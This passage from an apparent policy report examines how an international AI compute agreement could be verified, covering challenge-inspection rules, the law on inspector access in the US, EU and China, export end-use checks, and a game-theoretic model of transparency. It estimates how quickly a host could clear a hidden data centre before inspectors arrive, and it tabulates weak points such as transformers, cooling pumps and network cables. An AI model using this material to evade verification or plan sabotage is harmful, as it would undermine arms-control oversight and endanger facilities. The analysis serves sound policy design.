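The host could also obstruct an inspection when the agency chose the team. *Article X* requires inspectors whom both the accused state and the accuser have approved. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which would help if approval were final. If the host could still object after learning which building the team wanted to see, it could reject one inspector after another while its staff emptied the racks. The Chemical Weapons Convention prevents this by letting states reject inspectors in advance but not after notice of an inspection.

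A majority could also raise or lower the limit of 20 inspections a year, and one that disliked inspections could cut it to one. The limit would be safer in the treaty itself, with a stricter procedure for amending it.

Replacing the vote with the chemical weapons rule would bring the clause much closer to a unilateral right. Under that rule, an inspection would proceed unless three-quarters of the council voted against it, and neither the accuser nor the accused could vote. If the United States and China were the only members, neither could vote, so nobody could stop the inspection.

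Rivals might use such a right to harass each other, but the quota already limits harassment, and penalties could discourage it further. Requiring majority support for a request would mainly block well-founded requests that other governments would rather not support. The requirement might still be necessary to get a reluctant government to sign.

### What can leave a 10,000-chip site in a day

Suppose an inspection team wants to enter an undeclared building with 10,000 H100s. At eight chips to a server, that is 1,250 servers, each weighing about 130 kilograms. If two people with a lift can disconnect and load a server in 20 minutes, 18 pairs working without a break could remove them all in 24 hours. About 13 lorries could carry them away, at around 100 servers each.

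This is a rough estimate, and an unprepared host would be slower. But a government that expected inspections could keep crews and lorries nearby, and 36 pairs would need only half a day. It could also start before the 24 hours began, because *Article X* sets no deadline for the council's vote, and an accused state on the council would know about the request before the vote.

The draft tries to prevent removal by letting officials from the agency or any party watch the site during the 24 hours and inspect people and vehicles that leave. This is stronger than the equivalent rule for chemical weapons, but it works only if the watchers arrive in time. If they took six hours, 18 pairs could already have removed 324 servers with about 2,600 chips. The agency would need people stationed in the host's country, or parties would have to send staff from their embassies.

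The Chemical Weapons Convention would give the host much longer. Its annex, *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets these deadlines for an undeclared site, counted here from the shortest permitted notice:

| Event | Hours after the host receives notice |
|---|---|
| Inspectors arrive in the country | 12 |
| The host must start recording vehicles that leave the site | 24 |
| The host must bring the inspectors to the perimeter | 48 |
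| The host must give them access inside it | 120 |

All 13 lorries could leave before the host had to record any number plates. Once the inspectors reached the perimeter, they could search departing goods vehicles, subject to managed access, but they could not search people or their private cars, so someone could carry a trained model out on a hard drive.

Long delays do less harm in a search for chemical weapons than in an inspection of AI chips, because chemicals can leave residues in soil and on equipment. Particles at Yongbyon similarly revealed North Korea's plutonium, and an underground nuclear test can leak radioactive gas for weeks. An AI chip leaves no such trace of what it computed, and the operator can stop a training run and erase the keys to its encrypted records within seconds, even after inspectors reach the gate.

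A fast inspection is therefore much better at finding undeclared chips than at determining what they were used for. Under many agreements, finding the chips would be enough, because failing to declare them would already be a violation.

Even if the crew drove all 10,000 chips away in lorries that night, it couldn't remove the substation and chillers. The host would need a good explanation for a hall with 10 to 15 megawatts of power and cooling but no computers. It also couldn't use the chips again without a similar power supply elsewhere, so the demand for entry would at least have interrupted the project.

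Two hours' notice, as under the Additional Protocol, would give 18 pairs of workers time to remove only 108 servers, or about 9 percent of the chips. Such short notice would be possible only if inspectors were already nearby, so it would help most with an undeclared hall beside a declared data centre and very little with a warehouse in a distant province.

### More suspects than inspections

Inspectors also need to know which buildings to enter. Satellites, electricity records, chip sales and informants can all point to suspicious sites, but most of those sites may not be breaking any rules.

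For illustration, suppose a first search has narrowed a country down to 400 candidate buildings, and 2 of them are hidden data centres. A further screening catches 90 percent of real sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others:

Real sites flagged: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

Innocent buildings flagged: 398 × 0.05 = 19.9

The screening produces about 22 suspects on average, and only 1 in 12 is real. MIRI's quota of 20 inspections a year wouldn't cover the list. If the verifier used all 20, it would very probably find at least one of the data centres, but it would also search about 18 innocent buildings. With Stockholm's three inspections a year, the verifier would have about a one in four chance of finding even one.

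A second method can shorten the list. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, it would leave about 1.6 real sites and 1 innocent building out of the original 400, so roughly three in five suspects would be real. But there is a 19 percent chance that at least one of the methods would miss any given real site.

Independent evidence is hard to get. If both methods looked for cooling equipment, a cold store that caused a false positive in one would probably cause one in the other. Electricity records might not help much either, since cold stores also run day and night. A report from a technician or a shipment of servers to the address would be far more useful, because either would be rare at a cold store.

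False alarms also make it harder to win the council's vote, because a careful government would have to say that the suspected site was probably innocent. Yet inspecting a dozen such buildings would be a sensible way to search. A rule that required strong proof before each inspection would block much of this search, since governments want inspections when they lack proof.

These mistakes could lead inspectors into a host's military bases, private factories, or badly run warehouses that would embarrass their owners. A host with no hidden sites would still face about 20 suspicions a year from this screening, and might reasonably conclude that its rival was spying. With a quota, the host can accept that risk in advance, but a violator also knows how many searches it has to get through undetected.

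### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns in compute data should automatically trigger inspections, so that inspections don't depend on one government's willingness to accuse another. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, along with readings that operators volunteered. There is some precedent for the monitoring, though not for the automatic trigger. In their database, institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

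An automatic trigger would make it harder for a patron to frighten accusers into silence. It might also embarrass the host less, because an inspection after a routine alarm is less insulting than one after a rival's accusation. MIRI's draft already lets the agency's own analysts bring a case to the council without a complaint from any state, but the council still has to approve the inspection. To make the trigger automatic, the draft would have to remove that vote too.

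The software would also have to be very accurate. Suppose it checks 50 declared data centres once a day and raises a false alarm in 1 check out of 1,000. That gives about 18 a year, nearly all of MIRI's quota. A rate of 1 in 100 would give about 183. Negotiators would then argue over the software's settings much as they now argue over votes, with each host asking for a less sensitive alarm at its own sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to work out how to calibrate the triggers.

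An operator who knew the alarm's settings could stay just below them. Keeping the settings secret would prevent that, but then the host couldn't tell whether a real anomaly had set off the alarm or an official had triggered it without one.

Hidden sites are a more basic problem because they provide no readings. Grid data might include them if the host's utilities reported honestly. A gap between chip sales and declared inventories would be a better trigger for an inspection, since it requires no data from the hidden site. For example, an inspection could follow automatically whenever a company couldn't account for 1,000 chips. Inspectors could start with that company's offices and warehouses, but if the missing chips weren't there, they would need other evidence to find them.

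Automatic triggers therefore seem useful alongside a state's right to demand inspections, particularly at declared sites and companies. They can't replace that right, because a government may have an informant's report or a satellite image that no monitoring network would receive.

### What a refusal proves

A refusal breaks the agreement, but whether it also shows that the building contains undeclared chips depends on how often honest hosts refuse.

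In the screening example, 10 of the 120 suspected sites are real data centres. Suppose, again for illustration, that hosts refuse entry to 8 of those 10. If they also refuse entry to 1 in 10 of the other buildings, that adds 11 refusals, and most of the 19 refused buildings are still not data centres. If they refuse entry to only 1 in 100 of the other buildings, nearly nine out of ten refused buildings are data centres.

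Managed access protects honest hosts, so they have fewer reasons to turn inspectors away, and a refusal becomes stronger evidence of a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty both require a host that restricts access to try to show its compliance in another way, and their inspectors record how much access they received. These rules also help when a host lets inspectors in but makes an excuse for keeping one room closed.

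Past refusals have not always meant that a state was hiding weapons. North Korea did turn out to be building nuclear weapons. Iraq repeatedly obstructed UN inspectors in the 1990s, which convinced many governments that it was hiding stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, but investigators found none after the American-led invasion in 2003. The Iraqi case is an imperfect comparison, because the Security Council had imposed those inspections after a war, but it shows that a state can look guilty for reasons unrelated to the weapons.

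In January 2022, a month before it invaded Ukraine, Russia refused to let Latvia carry out a Vienna Document inspection in the Bryansk and Smolensk regions, citing the pandemic. Russian officers had inspected Latvian forces only weeks earlier. Latvia's defence minister called the reason a poor excuse and said it suggested that Russia wanted to hide its military movements.

The pandemic had disrupted inspections elsewhere, so a government could not have known from Russia's refusal alone that an invasion was coming, even though the refusal looks damning now. Satellite images of troops near the border were much stronger evidence. A refused inspection at a suspected data centre would likewise be stronger evidence if it followed a technician's report, a missing shipment of chips and 13 lorries at the gate.

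## The national law that lets an inspector in

A government can order its military to admit inspectors to its bases. But most large AI data centres belong to companies, which are not parties to the treaty. If the host country has no law requiring companies to admit inspectors, it may break the treaty even though it meant to comply.

The treaty alone may not serve as that law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that some treaty commitments bind the country under international law but aren't enforceable in US courts until Congress passes a statute to implement them. Even a statute can't give inspectors unlimited access, because the Constitution still applies to inspections under an international agreement. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and protects companies as well as people.

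The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for constitutional limits on inspectors' access. In a challenge inspection, the host state must give the greatest access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" concerning property and searches.

### Consent or a warrant

In 1998, Congress passed the law that implements the convention. Officials must first ask the owner of a site for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, officials need a warrant from a judge, and the kind of warrant depends on the type of inspection.

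A routine inspection requires an administrative warrant, for which officials don't need evidence of wrongdoing. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, so officials must show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe they will find evidence of a crime.

The administrative warrant reflects the Supreme Court's decision in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). A federal safety inspector had arrived at an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho and asked to see the working areas. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, without any complaint against it. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant, and the inspector didn't have one. The Court ruled for Barlow by five votes to three, but it made such warrants easy to get, because an agency only has to show that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

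That would suit routine visits to a declared AI campus if an agreement set a schedule or required sites to be drawn by lot. It fits less well when a rival government chooses the site, because the Court wanted to limit officials' freedom to pick their targets, and a unilateral right gives a foreign state that freedom. Congress could tell judges to issue a warrant whenever the site is on the declared list and the inspection quota isn't used up. A court might well accept this, since the list and quota would limit the choice, but no court has ruled on such a law.

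Getting a warrant for a suspected site is harder. In the earlier screening example, only 1 in 12 flagged buildings was a hidden data centre. Probable cause has no fixed percentage, but few judges would issue a criminal warrant on those odds. Adding a second, independent method raised the odds to about three in five, which might be enough. A criminal warrant also requires a crime, so Congress would have to make it an offence to keep undeclared chips.

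Congress set a lower standard for IAEA inspections in the 2006 law implementing the Additional Protocol, which lets officials use an administrative warrant when an owner refuses the agency access. An AI law could do the same for suspected sites, though a court might object if the inspection looked like a search for evidence of a crime.

Some businesses are so closely regulated that officials may inspect them without a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, so data centres are unlikely to qualify soon. Licensing may be more promising. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires its licensees to admit IAEA inspectors when the IAEA selects their facilities, and Congress could attach a similar condition to a licence for running large numbers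 of AI chips.

An AI law should also not copy the clause in the chemical weapons law that lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception. With that clause in an AI law, the United States could cancel its rival's unilateral right to inspect whenever it chose.

The law also sets a civil fine of up to $25,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, for obstructing an authorised inspection. An operator renting out 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would take in $4.8 million a day and could easily afford the fine. But knowingly obstructing an inspection is also a crime, and a judge can enforce a warrant.

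One provision worth copying lets an owner sue the US government for damages if an international inspector steals trade secrets. Companies can't sue the inspector themselves, so this gives them some protection, although damages wouldn't make a stolen model secret again.

### Photographs without a warrant

In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency asked to inspect a Dow Chemical plant in Michigan for a second time, and Dow refused. Instead of seeking a warrant, the agency hired a commercial photographer, who flew over the 2,000-acre site with a mapping camera at heights as low as 370 metres. Dow had fenced the site and guarded its gates, but it had not covered the equipment between its buildings. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the photography was not a search and so had not required a warrant.

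An AI campus is similar to Dow's chemical plant in that its chillers, substations and turbines stand in the open. The Dow decision suggests that the government may photograph them from any height where aircraft can lawfully fly. An operator can't prevent this by calling the layout of its cooling plant a trade secret, since Dow made a similar argument and lost. If a treaty allowed foreign observation flights, the owner would have little basis for objecting to ordinary cameras.

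The law on infrared scans is less certain. The Court said in *Dow* that highly sophisticated equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellite technology, might require a warrant. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it held that police needed a warrant to point a thermal imager at a house. A data centre isn't a home, and companies now sell thermal images taken from orbit, so a court would probably allow a scan of the chillers without a warrant. It might be less willing to allow a scan that showed which halls inside the building were running. Congress could avoid the problem by having the judge who approves an inspection also approve the scan.

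### Following exported chips

The United States already checks on some AI chips abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive technology and sends officers to see whether the goods are where they should be. In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped.

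Analysts in the United States choose which shipments to check. An export control officer then visits the buyer, looks for the goods and asks what they are for. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes three possible ratings: favourable, unfavourable and, if the officer can't finish the check, unverified.

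Few people do this work. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* lists export control officers in seven overseas locations. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said at a congressional hearing in February 2026 that there were only 11 of them, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. Officers posted abroad carried out about 88 percent of the year's checks, so if there were 11 officers all year, each averaged nearly 150. Inspecting 50 AI sites four times a year would take about 100 inspectors, on the earlier estimate. The administration has asked for 370 more enforcement positions for 2027, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, but many would be agents and analysts in the United States.

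In China the officers also need the host's consent. Under an understanding the two governments reached in 2004, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce arranges each visit and its officials go along. The ministry can therefore delay a check or not schedule it, so these visits depend more on the host's cooperation than treaty inspections do.

The United States can't force its way in, but it can stop selling. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* sets out the policy BIS adopted in October 2022:

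1. If the host government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days, BIS puts the buyer on its Unverified List. The buyer can no longer receive goods under licence exceptions, and must sign a statement before receiving goods that need no licence.
2. If the host still doesn't cooperate after another 60 days, BIS can move the buyer to the Entity List, which means that exporters need a licence to supply it and often can't get one.

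In February 2022 BIS added 33 Chinese entities whose checks it couldn't complete to the Unverified List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 33 Chinese Entities Now on Unverified List*. It can also put a buyer that obstructs checks on the Entity List, as it did in September 2025 with an Indian company, AR Sales, partly for evasive behaviour that had prevented checks or made them inaccurate (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

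The threat seems to have worked in China. A BIS official said China had allowed no checks for over two years before the new policy, and that the bureau completed more than 130 in the year after it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). But China also lifted its strict pandemic controls two months after the policy began, so the threat may not account for the whole increase.

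The inspector general's figures show a similar rise. They include Hong Kong, which may explain why they aren't zero in the years when mainland China allowed no visits:

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks after shipment |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |

That is about one check for every 14,600 exports. Most of those exports were not AI chips, so the ratio doesn't show how many chips BIS checked. The counts also include some checks that never happened. The auditors found 99 of the 642 still open in the bureau's system, and nobody had carried out 23 of those. Another 13 checks had gone badly, but nobody had added the companies to a watch list. Managers learned of the backlog only from the audit.

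The method also depends on the buyer wanting more American goods. A company that runs Huawei chips, or that bought its Nvidia chips from a smuggler, has much less to lose.

### The November 2026 rule

A Chinese developer that can rent chips in Malaysia doesn't have to import them. BIS addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance.

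For an H100, this measure is 989 (the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second) multiplied by 16 (the bits in each number), or about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, close to the figure of 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips would draw around 1 megawatt, a tenth of the smallest power draw that satellites can reliably detect, and would take about 13 months to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation.

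An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between linked data centres that work as one, because the rule counts them together. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule covers whoever holds the chips, even a foreign operator that had no part in importing them. Operators already serving these customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

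The rule makes suppliers do the checking and appears to give American officials no new right to enter a building. An exporter must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the duty extends to customers from unrestricted countries who train models for a Chinese company. A supplier can compare customer lists with ownership records, but a Chinese developer that rents through a well-disguised front company may go undetected.

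The rule may also go beyond what Congress has authorised. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress never passed the bill.

Separate licence requirements now apply to chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. American-owned recipients in the first five countries qualify for an exception, as long as suppliers report every month which chips went where. Reports like these could give a future inspectorate an independent list to compare with a host's declaration.

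### Bills to locate chips

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad, so that the department could tell if someone had diverted them. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. The mechanism could be software that reports a chip's location, or it could be "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved address. A draft published by the House Rules Committee also includes the on-site option.

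Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so a buyer could move chips back before each one. The text neither forbids nor requires random dates, and a department short of officers might choose software alone.

Congress hadn't passed the bill by early December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Nvidia has said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can show American auditors where its chips are.

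If the bill passes, a foreign data centre could have to accept American audits as a condition of buying chips. The buyer's consent would not bind the host government, which could still refuse to let American officials work there.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has given its executive, the Commission, direct powers over general-purpose AI models. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Three articles of the EU's AI Act set out what it can do:

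| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from the company that provides a model |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code |
| 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

None of them lets the Commission enter premises. Its evaluators can test what a model does and may be able to read the code behind it, but they can't go into the data centre to count chips. A provider that refuses access to the model risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

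The omission looks deliberate, because other EU laws let the Commission inspect the offices of suspected cartel members and of the largest online platforms. The AI Act regulates models that companies put on the European market, and documents and tests are usually enough to judge those. They would not help much in checking a limit on training. A company that only rents out computing power is normally not the model's provider, and the Act excludes research on a model before its release and AI used solely for military purposes. A secret training run could fall into any of these gaps.

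European states that joined an AI agreement would therefore need a new law on entry. The Commission's experience with another law suggests that even with a clear power to enter, disputes arise when the records are in another country.

### Nuctech and the servers in China

Nuctech is a Chinese maker of security scanners with subsidiaries in Poland and the Netherlands. In April 2024 the European Commission inspected both under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets it investigate whether foreign state support distorts competition in the EU. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) reports that inspectors asked for the mailboxes of employees in Europe, which were stored on the group's servers in China.

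Nuctech disputed that the Commission's powers went that far. It argued that handing over the data would break Chinese law, and asked the EU's courts to suspend the demands. The courts refused in August 2024 and again, on appeal, in March 2025, mainly because the company had not shown that complying would cause it serious and irreparable harm. The judges treated possible Chinese fines as financial damage and considered the risk of criminal punishment too uncertain. As of June 2026, the courts had not ruled on whether the demands were lawful.

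On 15 May 2026 China's Ministry of Justice, with other authorities, declared the EU's cross-border measures unlawful and forbade any organisation or individual to help carry them out. The conflict with Chinese law was no longer hypothetical, which weakened the courts' reasoning. An employee in Warsaw who opened a mailbox for the inspectors could now get colleagues in Beijing into trouble, but the EU could fine the company if the employee refused.

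The same could happen at an AI site. Inspectors at a Chinese cloud company's data centre in Europe might find that the job logs they need are on a server in Shanghai. The EU's inspection power covers any information the company can access, wherever it is stored, but China requires approval before such data go to foreign authorities. An AI agreement would have to settle which rule prevails, or require operators to keep a full set of logs on site.

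### China's secrecy and data laws

Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public. Chinese rules do not give independent outside evaluators continuing access to a laboratory during training. The companies' duties apply to public services, so they might not cover a model that a company never releases.

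Foreign inspectors in China would face laws written to keep such information from them. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, last revised in 2024, covers scientific and economic secrets as well as military ones. Officials have wide discretion over what counts as a secret, and could classify a data centre's layout or customer list. The criminal code allows a life sentence for passing state secrets to foreigners. A 2023 revision extended the Counter-Espionage Law to other documents and data that bear on national security, so a technician would take a serious risk by answering an inspector's question without written permission.

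Under separate rules, a company must pass a security assessment before it exports data that China classifies as "important". The cyberspace regulator normally has 45 working days (nine weeks) to complete the assessment, whereas MIRI's draft gives the host 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection. Checking the data inside China would avoid the export assessment but not the secrecy laws, because showing a secret to a foreigner can be an offence wherever it happens.

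These laws don't rule out a treaty. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, but it requires the authorities to handle foreign requests in line with treaties that China has joined. China has admitted international chemical weapons inspectors hundreds of times. An AI agreement would need advance approval for named types of record, so that no official has to decide during the visit whether a serial number is a state secret.

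China may find it easier than the United States to open a private building to inspectors quickly, because its officials generally don't need a judge's warrant for an administrative inspection. American negotiators will probably worry that a Chinese ministry could also withdraw access without having to justify the decision in court. Chinese negotiators can reasonably question whether the United States can keep a promise of access if a magistrate may refuse the warrant.

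### When two states claim the same data centre

A data centre's owner, chips and customers may all come from different countries. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 percent of them, weighted by investment. They use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and call the figure an initial estimate.

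Suppose an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips and rents them to a Chinese developer. Malaysia has authority over the site, and its trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The United States has authority over the operator and also claims it over the chips, even if they never entered the United States, because their makers used American technology. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American courts can make the company hand over customer data it holds abroad. China can order its developer not to cooperate.

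Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warns that Chinese customers may be unable to acknowledge in writing that American export controls apply to them. It suggests contracts in which each side promises to share the information the other needs to obey its own country's laws, without endorsing those laws.

These overlapping powers give the United States a good deal of information about the site, but only Malaysia can let an inspector in. An agreement between the United States and China that applied only to their own territories would not cover the site. If it covered every data centre their companies operate, Chinese inspectors would have a claim on the American company but no right to enter Malaysia.

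The INF Treaty offers a solution. The United States kept some of its missiles in five allied countries, and in December 1987 those countries signed an agreement with Washington to admit Soviet inspectors to the bases. The allies had little choice if they wanted the treaty, and there were few bases. But an AI agreement might need the consent of dozens of governments, some of which would ask for something in return, such as easier access to chips.

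### What each party would have to enact

Some of the necessary legal changes are easy to overlook. American export law, for instance, can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, so showing a Chinese inspector the inside of a server might require a licence. Rerunning customers' requests could also conflict with the law that restricts when companies may give the contents of private communications to the government.

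Before a first inspection, the United States and China would each have to pass or amend laws covering at least the following:

| What the law has to achieve | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Make operators declare their chips | A reporting duty, with a criminal offence for hiding chips | The same duty for companies, state bodies and the armed forces |
| Open a private site within the deadline | Administrative warrants for declared and suspected sites, with a judge on call | An order that binds local authorities and the security services |
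| Let inspectors see what they need | Exemptions from export licensing and communications privacy for agreed checks | Advance approval under the secrecy, data-export and counter-espionage laws |
| Protect staff who cooperate | Immunity from claims by customers | Immunity from prosecution and from blocking orders |
| Admit inspectors and their equipment | Visas issued in advance, legal immunity and customs clearance | The same |
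| Make obstruction expensive | Fines that rise with the size of the site, and power to shut it down | The same |
| Compensate owners for stolen secrets | A right to sue the government, as in the chemical weapons law | An equivalent claim or a state fund |
| Limit refusals on security grounds | No presidential veto over inspections within the quota | No equivalent veto for ministries or the military |
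| Cover data centres abroad | A duty on American operators to admit inspectors, and consent from each host state | The same for Chinese operators |

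## Whether these rights build trust, and why states refuse them

A government will pass such laws only if it expects to gain more from inspecting its rival than it loses by admitting the rival's inspectors. Supporters of inspection expect both sides to gain, because each has less to fear once it knows what the other is doing. The main objection is that inspectors who see enough to prove compliance may also see how to attack the site.

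### What reliable information can do

A government that knows little about its rival tends to plan for the worst. In the late 1950s many American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence agencies estimated that it had only 10 to 25 launchers. Even with this better estimate, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, since fear of Soviet missiles had been only one reason for its build-up.

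A government that sees its rival start work on a huge AI campus may assume a military purpose and build one of its own. Inspectors could tell it how many chips the rival's campus holds, even if they couldn't yet establish what the chips were computing.

Inspection rights can also give early warning. If an observation flight photographs the foundations of a data hall that would break a capacity limit, the inspecting state has a year or more to object before the chips are running. It would get much less warning of a forbidden training run on existing chips, which might be over in a month.

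A state that admits inspectors can benefit too. A government can offer to limit its AI projects if its rival does the same, but the rival has little reason to accept if nobody can check that the government keeps its promise. Wolfsthal (2020), a former White House arms-control official, writes in *Why Arms Control?* that binding, verified agreements arguably kept the American–Soviet arms race from getting worse. This can't be tested directly, because nobody can observe a Cold War without those agreements.

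Information also achieves little if governments don't act on it. NIPP (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to respond to violations because it wants to protect negotiations. The INF Treaty partly supports this, since the United States publicly accused Russia of a breach in 2014 but stayed in the treaty until 2019. On-site inspections had ended in 2001, and by the American account Russia first tested the forbidden missile in the late 2000s, so the case shows slow enforcement rather than a failure by inspectors.

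### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) conclude in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, despite the high cost of arms races, often because opening their facilities to inspectors is too dangerous. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this can't be the whole explanation, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

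In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, an agreement deters cheating if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that the secret programme succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that the other side detects the programme in that period if it hasn't yet succeeded.
- S is the reward for compliance, which the cheat loses once the other side finds out.
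- G is what the cheat gains from success, compared with the punishment for cheating.
- k is the cost of the programme.

For example, if λ is 10 percent, S is 10, G is 100 and k is 4, the other side needs at least a 56 percent chance of detecting the programme in each period. If better algorithms raised the chance of success to 12 percent and nothing else changed, the other side would need at least a 77 percent chance.

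The model assumes that a state will reveal a successful weapons programme because it wants its rival to know. That may not hold for AI, since a government with a powerful hacking system might prefer to keep it secret. If it did, the required chance of detection in the original example would rise from 56 to 67 percent.

Suppose that satellites and spies provide only a 30 percent chance of detection, and the agreement needs at least 56 percent. Inspections have to make up the difference, but more access also improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war. With enough access, that state would do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement, so the host has to allow less than that. If the host can safely allow enough access for 70 percent detection, any level between 56 and 70 percent would work. If it can safely allow only enough for 50 percent, no agreement is possible, even though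 both sides would be better off without the race.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed nothing of military use beyond whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With enough access, the inspecting state would detect cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would risk nothing by signing.

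This part of the argument applies least well to AI. It assumes that enough access makes detection certain, but methods for checking what a hostile state's chips compute are still mostly at the research stage. An AI agreement could therefore fail even if neither side had military secrets to protect.

### What inspectors learn at a data centre

Most of what inspectors need to see at a data centre would also help someone planning to disable it:

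| What inspectors see | What it tells them about compliance | How an attacker could use it | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Whether the site matches the declaration | To aim a missile | Everything at a large site, perhaps nothing at a small or underground one |
| Power supply | The most chips it could run | To find the transformer or fuel tank that the site can't do without | The large equipment, but not how it is wired |
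| Cooling plant | Another estimate of capacity | To overheat the chips by tampering with the pumps | The fans, but not the pipes or controls |
| Floor plan | Where to count chips | To choose which hall to hit | Very little |
| Network links | Whether sites could train a model together | To choose a cable to tap or cut | Very little |
| Guards and staff routines | Nothing | To break in or recruit an insider | Very little |

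Inspections would help a saboteur more than someone planning a missile strike. A strike requires little more than a site's coordinates, and the location of a large declared site is already known. A saboteur who knows which two transformers supply a campus, and what software runs its pumps, might be able to shut it down without firing a weapon. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace.

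The host can withhold much of this information. To check a capacity limit, inspectors need to know how much power reaches each hall. A sealed meter could measure that without giving them a wiring diagram. They do not need to see the software that controls the pumps.

Sites that contain other secrets are harder to open to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous where the military runs the facilities and the government tells the public little than where private firms run them and the press reports on them freely. This helps explain why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI agreement could likewise open commercial campuses to inspectors but not army data centres, and a state that wanted to cheat could then do so in the army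 data centres.

Another risk is that a challenge inspection can confirm the location of a site the rival only suspected. Even if the site turned out to be an ordinary command bunker with no AI chips, the rival would now know where it was and how to get in.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states should keep their data centres vulnerable. They expect any great power to intervene if a rival is building an AI that could dominate it or escape human control. The threatened state would first spy on the project and then secretly degrade the training run. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the cooling or power systems, and as a last resort bomb the site or threaten other targets. Knowing this, each government should hold back from trying to dominate the others. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement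 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the situation between the major AI powers.

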